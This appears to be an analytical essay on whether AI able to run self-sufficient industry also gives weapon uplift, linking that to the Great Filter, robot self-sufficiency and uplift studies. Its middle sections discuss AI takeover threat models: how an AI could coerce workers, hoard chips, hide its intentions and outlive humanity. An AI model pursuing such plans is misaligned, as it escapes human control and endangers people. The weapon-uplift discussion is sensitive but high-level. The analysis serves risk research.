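# Whether AI capable of autonomous industry necessarily also provides weapon uplift

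## Why the order of weapons and self-sufficient machines matters

Autonomous industry means mines, power plants, factories and robots that keep producing goods, repairing themselves and copying themselves without human labour. Nobody has built it. An AI able to run it would need to be good at many things, including chemistry, materials science, electronics and repairing machines that break in unexpected ways. A weapons programme draws on much of the same knowledge. People therefore ask whether an AI could run such an industry without also giving many actors a much better chance of obtaining a civilization-ending weapon, meaning one that could destroy industrial society beyond recovery.

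Whether AI capable of autonomous industry necessarily provides weapon uplift matters to anyone worried about the misuse of AI. Less obviously, it matters to astronomy, because the order in which the weapons and self-sufficient machines arrive could affect whether a civilization is detectable from afar. If the weapons spread while AI systems still depend on people to keep the power on, a war could destroy both the people and the machines, leaving no activity to detect. If the machines can already sustain themselves, they could outlive their makers and spread to other stars, where astronomers from another civilization might detect them.

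### The empty sky

The astronomical argument goes back to *The Great Filter*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998). Hanson listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads across space: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's current stage, and an explosion of colonization. Astronomers see nothing that has completed all nine, so at least one step must be very improbable. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. He expected successful colonists to be visible to astronomers, because a few members of a species are enough to start settling new places, and because advanced life would rearrange what it settled, for instance by surrounding a star with solar collectors that change its light. The colonists could be machines, and Hanson thought that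 small, self-copying machine intelligences might be making such journeys within a few centuries.

The hard step may lie ahead, and Hanson (2010) estimated the odds of passing it in *Beware future filters*. More than 10^20 stars are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilization, so fewer than one star in 10^20 gets through the whole filter. If a tenth of the filter, counted in powers of ten, is still ahead of humanity, our chance of getting through is less than one in 10^2, or 1%.

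The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that AI is the hard step. He assumed that every technical civilization develops AI early, and argued that AI advances much faster than the ability to live on several planets, so disaster comes while everyone is still on one planet. A civilization would then broadcast for perhaps 100 to 200 years. Garrett put this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of communicating civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying L by the rate of star formation and several other factors. With 0.1 for the astronomical terms and an optimistic 0.1 for the biological ones, N = 0.01 × L, or one or two civilizations at a time. Radio surveys that find nothing are consistent with this number, but they are not evidence that AI is the cause. Garrett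 notes that biologists put the biological terms many orders of magnitude lower, and with their values the galaxy is nearly empty whatever AI does.

Garrett's proposal describes two different disasters. In one, a superintelligence gets rid of its makers because it has no use for them. In the other, which involves no superintelligence, rival groups build AI into their weapons and military decisions, a conflict escalates faster than anyone intended, and something like a global nuclear war ends both the biological and the artificial civilization. Garrett wrote in The Conversation that the destruction could extend to "the AI systems themselves".

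The well-known visibility objection to the takeover version is that an AI that replaced its makers would itself spread, and astronomers would see it. Katja Grace argued in *SIA says AI is no big threat* (2010) that if an AI went on to reorganize the reachable universe, our star would have passed the entire filter. If anyone else's AI had done this, our part of the universe would already look reorganized, and arguably it doesn't. Hanson likewise wrote that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". His remark prompted a LessWrong post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), which drew out an awkward consequence. The more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should fear an AI takeover, and the more you fear a takeover, the more confident you should be that the filter is behind us. Anders Sandberg, who also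 holds the objection, has linked to a formal treatment by James Miller, *When two existential risks are better than one*. Miller argues that humanity can be in danger from either a filter ahead or an AI takeover, but not both, so convincing evidence for both might be better news than convincing evidence for one.

Most of the objection comes from Garrett's own remarks. He finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need biological support, and he says a post-biological civilization would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. If so, it is difficult to see why an AI that took over from its makers would leave no signs for us to detect.

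One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that we see no expanding machines because they travel at almost the speed of light and would arrive right behind their own light. Another replied that in such a universe nearly all the civilizations with empty skies would have arisen early, before the space filled up, so humanity's late and lonely position would still be surprising. AI might also simply choose not to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) attributes a version of this idea to the astronomer Sergey Popov, who thinks a rational AI would see little point in an expansion driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev disagrees. He estimates that a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light would cross the galactic disk in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age, and would need so little energy by an advanced civilization's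 standards that some civilizations would surely send a few.

Ivliev expects the spread to be quiet, with small probes and faint traces instead of rebuilt galaxies. This partly weakens the objection, because an empty-looking sky would then rule out less than Grace and Hanson suppose. His paper is conceptual, and his prediction of a quiet spread rests on a guess about motives. But he still thinks old civilizations of this kind would have left something nearby to find, so he places the filter before a civilization has AI-run industry beyond its home planet.

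In the weapons version of Garrett's proposal, the catastrophe comes at much the same point, before AI can sustain itself without people. If AI-enabled weapons destroy civilization then, nothing survives that astronomers elsewhere could detect.

AI may not be essential to such a story. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) modelled civilizations in which many people have a dangerous technology, and found that this alone could shorten the civilizations' lifetimes enough to make a Great Filter. AI could speed up the process by giving many people dangerous technology within years. It might also survive the civilization that built it, which leads to the visibility problem described earlier.

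### What the machines would lose

The weapons version depends on the AI being unable to keep itself running when the weapons go off, which is true for now. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, responded to the idea that an AI might kill everyone within the same second, which is popular among people who fear a sudden takeover. He argued that an AI that did this today would also destroy itself.

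Data centres draw electricity from a grid outside their control. People run the power plants on that grid, and the plants contain many parts that break, so people also have to make and fit replacements. The chips wear out too, and Heninger estimates that a GPU, the kind of processor on which AI systems run, lasts about 5 to 7 years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key companies at each stage and the stages scattered around the world. Much of the knowledge involved exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship and experience. Rival organizations have found it hard to copy, even when their own people were trying to learn it.

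Heninger allows that a clever enough AI might work all this out for itself, but says its future would then depend on skills it had never tried. Good robot hands would be of limited help, because most humans have excellent hands and still need long practice to do these jobs. If the AI tried to practise beforehand, people could spot it making semiconductors much more easily than they could spot it lying about its intentions. If it tried to persuade or coerce the existing workers, it would need the cooperation of a very large and widely scattered group.

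The part of Heninger's argument that matters for the filter is physical dependence: if the maintainers die, the machines stop, whatever anyone wants. He also argues that an AI with long-term goals would want to avoid killing its maintainers. That is some comfort against a calculating AI, but none against a war that nobody planned or a weapon that some human group releases. Heninger concedes that this motive might not restrain even an AI, since murder-suicide happens among humans.

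How soon they stop is less clear. A commenter on the article agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days after a takeover, but thought the real question was how many. The commenter complained that Heninger had made no effort to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems, and so had overstated the difficulties "by failing to notice obvious partial mitigations". These might include hoarding unused chips, running far fewer of them, using older and cruder designs, or keeping a small skilled workforce alive. The AI would need to reproduce only enough of today's chip industry to survive while it learned the rest.

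This is a good objection to Heninger's conclusion about takeover. It also matters for the filter, because it makes the distinction between dependent and independent machines less clear. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, calls AI self-sufficient when it and the industry that sustains it could go on growing if every human died. An AI with a warehouse of spare chips is not self-sufficient in that sense, but it has more time to become so. Most of the workarounds need preparation, though, so they help an AI that has been planning a takeover far more than one surprised by a human war, and the filter scenarios mostly involve an AI that is surprised.

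Researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, found the same dependence when they studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer described their 2025 finding in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no scenario could be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tested it against nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but that they could not rule it out. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that pose the threat, persuade humans to help, hide what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. It would need that last ability because survivors would scatter and isolate themselves, so killing them all would take further action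 long after society had begun to collapse, and an AI that stopped working when the power grid failed could not take that action.

If Vermeer's team is right, an AI that deliberately drives humanity extinct must already be able to run without people. It would survive and be free to spread, so the visibility objection applies to it in full. For AI to act as a Great Filter that leaves nothing visible, it would therefore have to cause something short of deliberate extinction. The RAND team set that case aside because they were interested only in complete extinction and did not count the collapse of society.

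The difficulty with collapse is that people recover. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Rebuilding chip factories is much harder than reviving the species, and survivors might never manage it. But Hanson counts a million years as cosmologically short, and on that scale a civilization that took ten thousand years to recover would have lost almost nothing. The weapons version therefore depends on collapses from which the survivors never recover. Nobody can test that assumption, and it is the weakest part of the story.

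### Four meanings of "necessarily"

All of this would matter less if self-sufficient machines reliably came long before the weapons. That order would be impossible if the bundling claim were true. The claim is that any AI able to run autonomous industry can thereby give substantial weapon uplift. Uplift is how much having the AI increases an actor's chance of obtaining a working weapon. Nielsen (2025) defends a similar claim in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it confers and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, and that whether a "rogue" system escapes control is secondary. The bundling claim is narrower than Nielsen's because it ties the danger to one particular ability, but it is also stronger because it covers any AI with that ability.

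The claim that AI capable of autonomous industry necessarily also provides weapon uplift is more or less bold depending on what "necessarily" means. The word can be read in at least four ways, which call for different evidence.

| Reading | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| True by definition | Being able to run autonomous industry already includes being able to help with weapons | A coherent description of an industrial AI that cannot help with weapons, even if nobody could build it |
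| True of any feasible AI | No civilization could in practice build an industrial AI without the weapon ability | One such AI, or a sound design for one |
| True of AI as now built | Industrial AI that developers make by today's methods will have the weapon ability | An industrial AI made by those methods that gives no substantial uplift |
| Merely likely | Most industrial AIs will have the weapon ability | Good evidence that most would lack it |

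The definitional reading is the easiest to dismiss, because one coherent counterexample refutes it. An industry run by a million narrow controllers, each able to operate one kind of machine and unable to answer questions, is such a counterexample. Perhaps nobody could ever make that work, but the description does not contradict itself.

If the bundling claim is false on every reading, weapons and self-sufficient machines belong to separate branches of technology and may arrive centuries apart, in either order. Some civilizations would then get the machines long before the weapons. If the claim is true, it rules out that long lead, because an AI that could run the factories could also help with the weapons. Help with weapons might still come earlier, from a weaker AI or without AI, since the claim runs in only one direction. The short race begins once an AI could run an industry, because somebody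 must still build the mines and the robots, and meanwhile anyone with access to the AI could be working on a weapon.

A fixed order, in which help with weapons never comes later than the ability to run industry, has to hold for every civilization, including those that build AI in ways no human has thought of. The claim that AI able to run industry also helps with weapons must therefore be true of any feasible AI. A short race on Earth requires only that the claim be true of AI as now built, and that developers still build it that way when it becomes able to run industry. If the claim is only likely, so is the race. That is enough to worry a government but not enough for a reliable Great Filter, because a single civilization that got self-sufficient machines before the weapons could spread across the galaxy.

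A short race could also happen without bundling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. Weapons and self-sufficient machines might then arrive close together because all technology was advancing quickly, even if different AI systems produced them. In that case, keeping weapon knowledge out of the industrial AI would not prevent the race, because another system could supply it.

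## What industry without humans would require

Even the most automated factories have human workers. They carry parts to the machines and fix the machines when they stop, while people outside the factory run the power plants and make the spare parts. In an autonomous industry, machines would do all of this physical and mental work.

In January 2026, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as AIs that could keep copying themselves without humans until they hit hard physical limits. She noted that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had suggested a similar test for artificial general intelligence the year before. Her definition depends on more than ability. Suppose an AI could do every job in the chain, but people still built and maintained the power plants. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots in time to save the grid, in which case it would be able to run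 industry but would not be self-sufficient.

Cotra doesn't expect that gap to last. She thinks companies will automate as soon as AI can do the work, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. The gap still matters because the bundling claim is about ability. If the claim is true, an AI able to run industry could help with weapons even if nobody had put it in charge of a power plant, but it would need to control power plants to survive the resulting war.

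In another post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages in the shift from machines that depend on people to machines that don't. She started with farming. If no human could do any farm work, the tractors would sit in the fields and we would starve, just as people would have in the year 1000. Without the machines, yields might fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because farmers and tractors depend on each other.

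Machines reach adequacy in a sector when they can produce something by themselves, however little. They reach parity when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the humans. They reach supremacy when removing the humans would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner can only help a computer by agreeing with it. Cotra says no major sector has reached even adequacy, though AI research may be close. The sector that matters most for self-sufficiency is what she calls AI production, meaning chips, chip factories, the companies that equip them, power plants and everything else that AI runs on. (She infers that supremacy there would bring supremacy at almost any physical goal, including blowing things up.)

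AI production would be self-sufficient once the machines could replace what they lose. That threshold lies between adequacy and supremacy. Machines that made a few chips a year while thousands wore out would be adequate, but they would eventually run out of working chips.

### The jobs that people do now

Cotra sorts the work by purpose. To avoid powering down, the AIs would have to keep repairing and replacing the equipment that sustains them. To make more copies, they could at first compress themselves into smaller models that need less hardware, but eventually they would have to dig up quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, and build facilities to house and power the chips. To keep growing, they would have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short.

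Her list runs together some jobs that machines would need at once and others that could wait for years. Separating them gives roughly this:

| Job | What it involves | What it is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Replacing worn parts in power plants, buildings and robots | Survival, from the first day |
| Fault diagnosis | Finding out why something has stopped, including when the manual is no help | Survival, from the first day |
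| Power | Running plants and the grid, and later building new ones | Survival, from the first day |
| Precision manufacture | Making motors, bearings, instruments and other spare parts | Survival, once the spares run out |
| Chip making | Producing wafers and etching circuits into them | Survival, once the existing chips wear out |
| Refining | Turning ore or scrap into usable metal and silicon | Survival, once stocks of material run out |
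| Mining | Digging up ore, quartz and fuel | Survival, once stocks and scrap run out |
| Construction | Putting up data centres, factories and power plants | Mostly growth, since buildings last for decades |
| New science | Inventing replacements for resources that have run short | Long growth only |

Cotra lists chip making as a requirement for growth, but Heninger pointed out that chips wear out. AIs that couldn't make new ones would still die out, only more slowly. Surviving for a few decades therefore requires almost everything in the table except new science.

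Researchers disagree about how soon new science would become necessary. Cotra thinks that growth over many orders of magnitude would take the AIs far beyond what humans know, and that they might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, or with geomagnetic storms. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks they could expand a great deal using existing knowledge. Economists usually say that a rich economy needs new ideas to grow. Binder replies in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this is true only of an economy that can't manufacture workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023), a review of the economics, similarly distinguishes automating production, which lets machines copy themselves, from automating research, which lets them improve themselves. It finds that automating production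 alone would raise growth dramatically.

Binder's technical write-up, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, estimates when resources would run short. Building four times today's stock of factories and equipment would use up most of the world's oil, but coal, solar and nuclear power could replace it. In an economy ten times the present size, miners would be working copper ore of about 0.15%, compared with 0.5% today. That is close to the point where the metal stops forming separate grains and becomes far harder to extract, but aluminium is plentiful and could replace copper in most electrical uses. So an AI that needed only to survive, or to grow severalfold, could manage with engineering that is already in textbooks.

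This makes the bundling claim harder to defend. An AI that has to discover new physics and chemistry is obviously a powerful scientist and could plausibly help with weapons. An AI that only has to keep a known industry going might mainly need to be very good at maintenance. I don't think maintenance and research are cleanly separate, though, because finding out why a chip factory has started producing bad chips can be a small research project.

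### Making every part

Engineers say a system has closure if it can make all its own parts. In the summer of 1980, a NASA team tried to design a factory with closure that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" with robots to mine the soil and pave the site, a chemical plant to extract the elements, a workshop to turn them into parts, and more robots to assemble the parts. The team wanted the seed to produce its own weight in new machinery every year.

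The factory would need closure of matter, energy and information, meaning that it would have to turn raw material into everything it contained, generate enough power to do so, and control the whole operation. To check the parts, you imagine taking every machine apart and ask whether the factory could make each piece. A later paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, adds that the factory must also make every tool used to make the pieces.

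Any machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which may require more machines. The NASA team showed that whether this process ends depends on how many new kinds of part each kind requires on average. Suppose a factory has 100 kinds of part, making them takes 50 new kinds, making those takes 25 more, and so on. The list stops growing at 200. If the average is more than one, the list never stops growing and closure is impossible. The team was confident that the average for real industry is below one, because the world's machines, with people operating them, already make all the world's machines.

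That argument works for something as big as the world economy, but the team didn't know how small a closed system could be. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had reached 90 to 96% closure. Engineers called the missing few percent "vitamin parts" because the factory would need only small amounts but couldn't do without them. They included ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics. The team estimated that going from about 90% to full closure of materials would mean processing ten to a thousand times as much lunar soil. A lunar base could import the missing parts from Earth, but an AI whose makers had died would have nobody to supply them, and it would be especially badly off without microelectronics.

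Binder instead started with a whole economy and removed the people. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for instance, buy electricity, ore and machining. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder replaced the workers with robots and computers, added the cost of making those, and asked whether the industries could supply one another and have anything left over.

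In the technical version, x is a list of what each industry produces in a year. Part of it, Ax, goes to other industries as materials. Another part, Dx, replaces equipment that has worn out. Whatever remains can become new equipment. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, the accounts balance when

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where K is the amount of equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The solution gives both the mix of industries that grows fastest and its growth rate. If g is above zero, the economy more than replaces itself. Binder finds that it is well above zero, high enough to double output in about a year, and that even tenfold higher costs for robots and computing wouldn't change the picture much.

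The requirements may be lighter than the tables suggest. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, a later instalment, removes things that industry buys only because it employs humans, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems. It also lets the machines use the cheapest recipe from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for 97 products that are comparable across the decades. In Binder's model, the oldest recipes were often the cheapest for heavy industry, because they used more labour and less machinery. An AI that had lost the newest steel mills could therefore fall back on simpler ones, but it would have no older option for robots and computing, for which only the 2017 recipes exist.

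Chips are also where the method is weakest. A commenter on the first instalment expected advanced chip making to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that it was too small a share of the equipment an economy needs, but conceded that he might be missing bottlenecks hidden inside larger categories. This is a serious weakness for assessing closure, because a part that accounts for almost none of the cost can still stop production if nobody can make it, which is the problem with vitamin parts. Binder assumes from the start that machines could do all the work, so his calculation shows only that a closed industrial economy could produce enough to copy itself.

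### Hands, breakdowns and the last 1%

The robots in Binder's central estimate each cost $30,000 and replace about four full-time employees by working day and night. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubts that anything like this is close. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

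Lee's first worry is that robots' hands aren't good enough. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and robots lack the many touch sensors in human hands. Cotra thinks the main problem is inadequate AI, as it was with self-driving cars. Binder agrees, pointing out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers operated by a cable, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Engineers can also mount tools directly on a robot's arm, so it doesn't need to hold tools designed for fingers.

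Recent results give some support to both sides. Figure, an American robot maker, reported in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56% of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes they had never seen. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. If the robots' bodies were the same in both tests, better training accounts for most of the improvement, as Cotra would expect. But these are the company's own figures, and a robot that completes 56% of household tasks is still far from reliable enough to work unsupervised in a power plant.

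Factory work is going better, partly because it is simpler. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese car-parts workshop where humanoid robots load and unload parts with a success rate above 98%. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps to reach that rate, and they take 35 to 40 seconds to do a job that takes a skilled worker 15. According to the article, humanoids are at least eight years away from welding, painting and wiring.

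Binder's examples are good evidence that crude hands can do skilled work under human control, but they don't show that the hands can do it cheaply or for long, which is Lee's second worry. A human body heals and can work for decades. If a robot's elbow motor wears out after a week, the robot has to go back to the factory. Cotra asked whether we should extrapolate from rising production, as people do with solar panels and batteries. Lee agreed that this works for numbers and cost, but said that repair is a separate problem. Lee's argument is stronger because in an industry without people, other robots have to do the repairs. If a robot needs more repair work than it can do in its lifetime, the population shrinks no matter how many robots the factories build at first.

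There is little public evidence on how long robots last. Under30CEO's *Humanoid Robots Head to the Factory Floor at AGCO* reports that Agility Robotics claims more than 65,000 hours of real-world operation for its Digit robot, about as many hours as 32 full-time workers work in a year. The dozen or so robots in the Chinese workshop ran for around 1,000 hours in their first year and handled over 60,000 parts. At their current speed, one robot could handle that many parts in under 700 hours, so the 1,000 hours is probably the total for all of them, or about two working weeks each. City News Service reports that their time between failures meets the required standard but gives no figure.

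Most other companies are still running trials:

- LG's wheeled robot carried washing-machine tops and loaded drain pumps in an initial test in Tennessee, as Observer's *LG Chairman Koo Kwang-mo Takes His Nvidia Robotics Deal to Tennessee* (2026) reports.
- Volvo is teaching robots in Belgium to place parts in two fixtures, and hopes to use them in production by mid-2027. They can carry 8 kilograms continuously and run for five hours on a charge, according to eWeek's *Volvo's Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot*.
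- The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, as Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports.
- Tesla has begun production of its Optimus humanoid in California, and Elon Musk says customers could receive some next year, according to Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*.

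Numbers are rising quickly all the same. City News Service expects Chinese shipments to grow from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026.

Lee's third worry is that robots will do 99% of a job and leave the rest to people. A fixed arm is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and only needs someone to put a box of parts beside it, so companies have little reason to automate that task. The remaining work is also spread across many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Even at 98%, the Chinese robots could each fail about every half hour, and at present a human can step in.

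Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. That is a good answer about growth but not about self-sufficiency, because after a catastrophe nobody would be left to do the twentieth task. Cotra's answer is more relevant here, since she expects general-purpose robots to learn the leftover tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from the same broad training. The robots could learn unfamiliar jobs, and some of what chip workers know but have never written down, by reading textbooks and trying things. Nobody has demonstrated this at close to the scale required.

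Cotra also thinks AI might skip the robots by designing small self-copying machines that work more like living things. Lee accepts that a sufficiently clever AI would probably find a way to do something like this, but thinks it could take decades. This route would require new science at the start, whereas an AI relying on ordinary factories could put that science off for a long time.

### Industry with a few directed humans

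An AI could also direct human workers. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand people with no special training, wearing cameras and earpieces, while an AI told them what to do. She later said she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots and doing only the odd jobs that the robots couldn't. Lee thought a society run through earpieces would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, although he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. He didn't think thousands would be enough, because so many mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces need somebody on the spot. He first guessed tens of millions, but later said he wasn't sure of the number.

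Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map all of these dependencies and track how the number falls, since an AI that needed only a few hundred people might be able to coerce them or find volunteers. Such an AI would still not be self-sufficient, and it would eventually stop if a war killed those people. But because the workers would have no expertise, the AI would have to supply nearly all the technical knowledge. If Lee is right about the timing, an AI could have that knowledge at least ten years before any industry can run without people.

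## What weapon uplift means and how it is measured

An AI that knew enough to direct an industry might still be of little use to someone who wants a weapon. To find out, you have to compare the same actor's chances with and without the AI. If p₀ is the actor's chance of obtaining a working weapon without it, and p₁ is the chance with it, then

uplift = p₁ − p₀

Discussions of AI often give the ratio p₁/p₀ instead, which can make a small uplift look large. Suppose a lone amateur has to get through five stages: idea, design, materials, production and delivery. (All the numbers here are invented.) The amateur already has the idea, and the chance of getting through each later stage, once reached, is 20% for design, 10% for materials, 5% for production and 20% for delivery. Multiplied together, these give a 1 in 5,000 chance of success. Now add an AI that raises the chance of a good design to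 80% and helps with nothing else. The amateur is four times as likely to succeed, but the chance is still only 4 in 5,000. The uplift is 3 in 5,000, or 0.06 percentage points.

The hardest stages limit how much help with the others can achieve. A perfect design would raise the amateur's chance only fivefold, to 1 in 1,000, because almost everyone would still fail at materials, production or delivery. Making production certain instead would raise it twentyfold. This matters for the bundling claim because an AI able to run mines and factories would know a great deal about materials and production, the stages where a chatbot that only explains things is least useful.

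### Whose chances, and compared with what

The same AI can give different actors very different uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes lone actors, organized groups, insiders and states. A lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, and still lacks skill and equipment. A group can pool its members' skills and facilities, so it can do more with the same information. An insider can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. A state already has specialists, so AI multiplies its chance of success by less, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. In another invented example, a state programme's chance rises from 50% to 60%. The ratio is only 1.2, but the uplift is ten percentage points, more than 150 times the amateur's.

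Most public studies test novices, but trained users are already a practical concern. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of the models could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026).

Uplift also depends on what the actor would have used instead. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compare a model with a baseline of public tools such as a search engine. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their standard for reporting such tests, that search engines now include AI, so people in the group without AI may still get some help from it. As the baseline improves,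 measured uplift can fall even though actors who use the model are no less dangerous than before.

Some researchers compare AI with human experts. This shows whether an AI could replace an expert adviser, which matters to someone who can't find one, but it doesn't measure how much more the AI would help that person than a library and a search engine would.

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts RAND's broad definition, any improvement in human performance from access to AI, with the UK AI Safety Institute's focus on how bad actors might use AI to do harm. A student who writes better essays with a chatbot has received uplift in RAND's sense.

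Studies also differ in which stages of acquiring and using a weapon they cover. Gupta and colleagues' chemical and biological scenarios went from getting materials to using the weapon. In their nuclear scenario, participants had to plan how to acquire nuclear material and smuggle it across a border, but not how to build a bomb. A finding of no uplift in the nuclear scenario is therefore not evidence about whether AI helps with bomb-making.

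### Killing many people and ending civilization

Gupta and colleagues counted a weapon as serious if it could cause at least 100 casualties, a sensible minimum for a study of terrorism. A civilization-ending weapon would also have to prevent recovery, which even a disease that killed almost everyone might not do. A model could therefore give large uplift by the 100-casualty standard but none toward ending civilization.

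Mass-casualty weapons already exist, so to help someone make one, an AI has to find, explain and troubleshoot what other people have already worked out. A biological weapon able to end civilization would probably have to be new. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and researchers confirmed that it worked. They stress that predicting what a biological molecule does, designing a new one, making a living organism and making a dangerous one are separate technical achievements. Success at the first three doesn't show that the fourth is close.

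Nuclear weapons are different because the design is old and the quantity matters more. One bomb could kill a great many people, but ending industrial society would probably take a large arsenal. Helping a group get one bomb is much less help than getting it thousands, which would take an industry.

Even if AI gives novices no uplift, that is weak evidence about whether it helps states and well-funded teams, who are the most likely to come near a civilization-ending weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that data about weapons is often classified, particularly where states are using the AI. Public evidence is therefore scarcest for the actors most relevant to the Great Filter.

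### Novices in a real laboratory

The best public evidence on novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. Together, these tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

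Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people to two groups. Seventy-six could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This gives no sign that AI helped, but nine successes are too few to support much of a conclusion either way. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

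The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four of the tasks, all except the final step of assembling DNA.

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, and about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, even though the raw completion rate was slightly lower with AI, because the model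 also used the better results from the other tasks. The analysis was post hoc, meaning that the researchers hadn't committed to it before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is most useful for its upper limit, which suggests that an average gain much above 2.5 times is unlikely for those models and users.

One of the models available in the trial, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of experts on a written test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Bengio and colleagues report. But Hong and colleagues found that models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Those who used AI more did no better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the opinion of AI fell among people who had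 it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial covered only part of what a weapons maker would have to do. The researchers supplied a stocked laboratory and simplified some of the work, and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but at the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

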